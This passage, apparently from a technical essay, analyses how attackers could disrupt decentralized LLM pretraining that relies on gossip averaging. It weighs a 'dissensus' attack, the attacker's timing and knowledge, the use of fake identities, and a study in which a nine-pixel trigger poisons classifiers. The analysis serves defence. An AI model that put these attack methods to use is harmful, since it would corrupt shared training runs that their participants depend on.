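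*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) introduces GASLoC, which gives each worker one or two random partners per round. SPICE (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) sends only a small share of the parameters to each partner, so a worker can have more partners. One of its tests trained a 134-million-parameter model on 32 workers.

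| Run or method | How updates are combined | Can an attacker send different workers different models? |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | All-reduce among approved participants | Only by corrupting the joint calculation |
| Covenant-72B | Equal average of up to 20 public files | Only by replacing a file during downloads |
| INTELLECT-2 | Trusted machines compute every update | No |
| NoLoCo | Averaging in random pairs | Yes, in different rounds |
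| GASLoC | Averaging with one or two random partners | Yes |
| SPICE | Partial models sent to several random partners | Yes |

The three gossip methods meet the attack's most basic requirement because workers hold different models and the averaging step doesn't check whether a worker sends the same values to everyone. But the methods, like RPEL, choose partners at random, so there is no fixed bridge to attack.

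### Partners that change every round

He et al. assume a fixed graph and leave changing graphs for later work. A fixed, sparse graph is realistic for sensors that can reach only nearby devices. Computers on the internet can usually contact any other computer, so limiting each one to a few partners is a way to save bandwidth, and the partners can change.

Random pairing spreads information quickly even though each worker has only one partner at a time. The averages that Cagnasso and colleagues derive for GASLoC imply that one round of plain averaging in random pairs removes n/(2(n − 1)) of the consensus distance among n workers, which is 53% for twenty workers and close to half for any large network. By contrast, gossip in the dumbbell of twenty workers needs about 22 rounds to halve the consensus distance between the cliques.

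The original attack has no effect in this scheme. If a worker's only partner in a round is an attacker, there is no pull from an honest neighbour for the attack to reverse. The attacker wastes one exchange, but the worker will probably meet an honest partner in the next round.

An attacker could instead try to cancel the average pull of a worker's honest peers over many rounds. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are attackers. An honest worker meets one of its 89 honest peers about nine times as often as it meets an attacker. Each hostile message would have to be 8.9 times as far from the worker's model as the average of its honest peers, in the opposite direction. An equal distance is enough at the bridge of a dumbbell. The worker would also keep moving towards its honest peers between attacks. Clipping would limit the effect of these distant messages, as long as the clipping radius was no larger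 than the usual distance between honest models.

When workers are paired at random, an attacker's mixing weight is 1/2 whenever it meets an honest worker. The honest workers also never form a connected graph within a single round, because each pair is separate from the others. The guarantees for ClippedGossip assume a connected honest subgraph, so they do not directly apply to random pairing, even though plain gossip works well over many rounds.

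In SPICE, a worker averages its value for each parameter only with the values it receives for that parameter. In one configuration, each worker has four partners that each send 3.125% of the parameters. If partners chose parameters independently, a value sent by an attacker would be the only one received for that parameter about 91% of the time, and would get a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/5. Honest partners may choose similar parameters, which would make this less common. However, the attacker can change only a small part of the model with each message.

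The protection depends on how the network chooses partners. GASLoC and SPICE need all workers to agree on a random order, and an attacker who could influence that order could keep placing itself between the same groups. Choosing nearby partners to save bandwidth could also bring back tightly connected groups with few links between them.

### What the attacker must know in time

He et al. assume that attackers have complete knowledge of the system. In Covenant-72B, much of this knowledge is available to any participant, because everyone holds the shared model and can read the uploads. Lidin et al. list copying another participant's upload before the deadline as a threat. However, this knowledge does not help an attacker create dissensus in that run.

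Attackers know less when gossip partners are random. Suppose each worker in GASLoC has two partners, and an honest worker A is partnered with an attacker and another honest worker B. The attacker receives A's model but not B's. With 10 attackers among 100 workers, there is only about a 9% chance that B's other partner is an attacker who can pass on B's model. Otherwise, the attackers would have to estimate B's model from earlier rounds.

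The attacker also needs to receive honest models before it sends its own. Synchronous rounds help it, because each worker waits for all its partners before averaging. Sending a model with 6.8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 18 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, but the attacker does not have to wait for the whole model. The dissensus formula treats each parameter separately, so the attacker can calculate and send each part of its reply as the corresponding parts of the honest models arrive.

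NoLoCo may give an attacker even more time. Kolehmainen and colleagues point out that partners can exchange their starting models before the next 50 training steps, then exchange only the changes made during those steps. An attacker could use the training period to prepare a false change. If workers instead averaged whatever models had arrived, and did so at unpredictable times, the attacker would have to guess which honest models its message needed to offset.

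### Attackers at the best-connected workers

On a fixed graph, an attacker also needs the right position. No test on a deployed network shows how easily an attacker could get into that position. Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) simulated a different attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* and showed how much position can matter. They trained simple digit classifiers on 100 or 150 workers, up to 30% of them attackers. The attackers added a nine-pixel mark to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as zeros, so that honest workers would learn to read any marked digit as zero.

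In one set of tests, 45 of 150 workers were attackers, chosen either at random or for having the most links. In a network where a few workers had very many links, choosing the best-connected workers lowered accuracy on normal images by an average of 38 percentage points more than choosing at random, and raised the success of the hidden mark by 48 points more. In a small-world network, where numbers of links varied less, the choice made little difference, only 1 point on one measure and 6 on the other. The paper's results and conclusion are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which measure.

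The attackers' position in the network did not always matter more than their number. In a test on the uneven network with workers joining and leaving, 40 randomly placed attackers did about 5% more harm than 20 attackers with the most links.

To simulate joining and leaving, Pham and colleagues gave each worker a 20% chance of being online in any round. Training became slower, but the attack usually had a similar effect as with everyone online. It did less harm only when workers sent their whole model in each message. However, the attackers were offline as often as everyone else. If 45 attackers stayed online, only about 21 of the 105 honest workers would be online in a typical round, so attackers would make up roughly two thirds of the active network. Pham and colleagues planned to test attackers that stay online.

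These results do not carry over directly to dissensus. Poisoners follow the averaging procedure and alter only their training data. They rely on gossip to spread the effect of that data, so they benefit from good connections throughout the network. Dissensus attackers alter the messages themselves to stop gossip from working, which is why a bridge suits them better. The classifiers in the experiment also had a convex loss, so two good models could not have had a bad average.

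### Fake identities

With random partners, an attacker's position matters less and its number of identities matters more. He et al. set aside Sybil attacks, in which one machine pretends to be many. False names do not necessarily give an attacker more links to honest workers on a network of physical links, but with random partners, the chance of meeting an attacker depends on its share of the registered names. If one machine registers 100 times alongside 100 honest workers, it will supply about half of everyone's partners. Its messages would then need to be only about as far away as the average honest model to cancel the average honest pull, instead of 8.9 times as far.

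INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience limited this risk by approving participants. Covenant-72B relied partly on cost, since each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end B200 processors. Gauntlet also assigns different data to each participant and checks whether their update helps more on that data than on other data, which should catch someone who submits the same work under several names. In its first run, Gauntlet also based rewards on the square of each participant's score, so that one strong entry would usually earn more than several weak ones.

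These measures discourage people from collecting rewards without doing the work. They would not stop an attacker with enough hardware to do real work under several names. Lidin and colleagues report at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on the number of registered identifiers. They call this a lower bound because an identifier can change owners, but it is a lower bound only if nobody used several identifiers.

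Gauntlet's checks would also be difficult to use with gossip, because they compare participants against one shared model. Lidin and colleagues tried an earlier version in which models could partly diverge. They found it hard to tell whether scores differed because of the quality of a contribution or because the participant's model differed from the validator's. An open network that used gossip would need another way to judge contributions, and differences between honest participants' models could make hostile messages harder to recognize.
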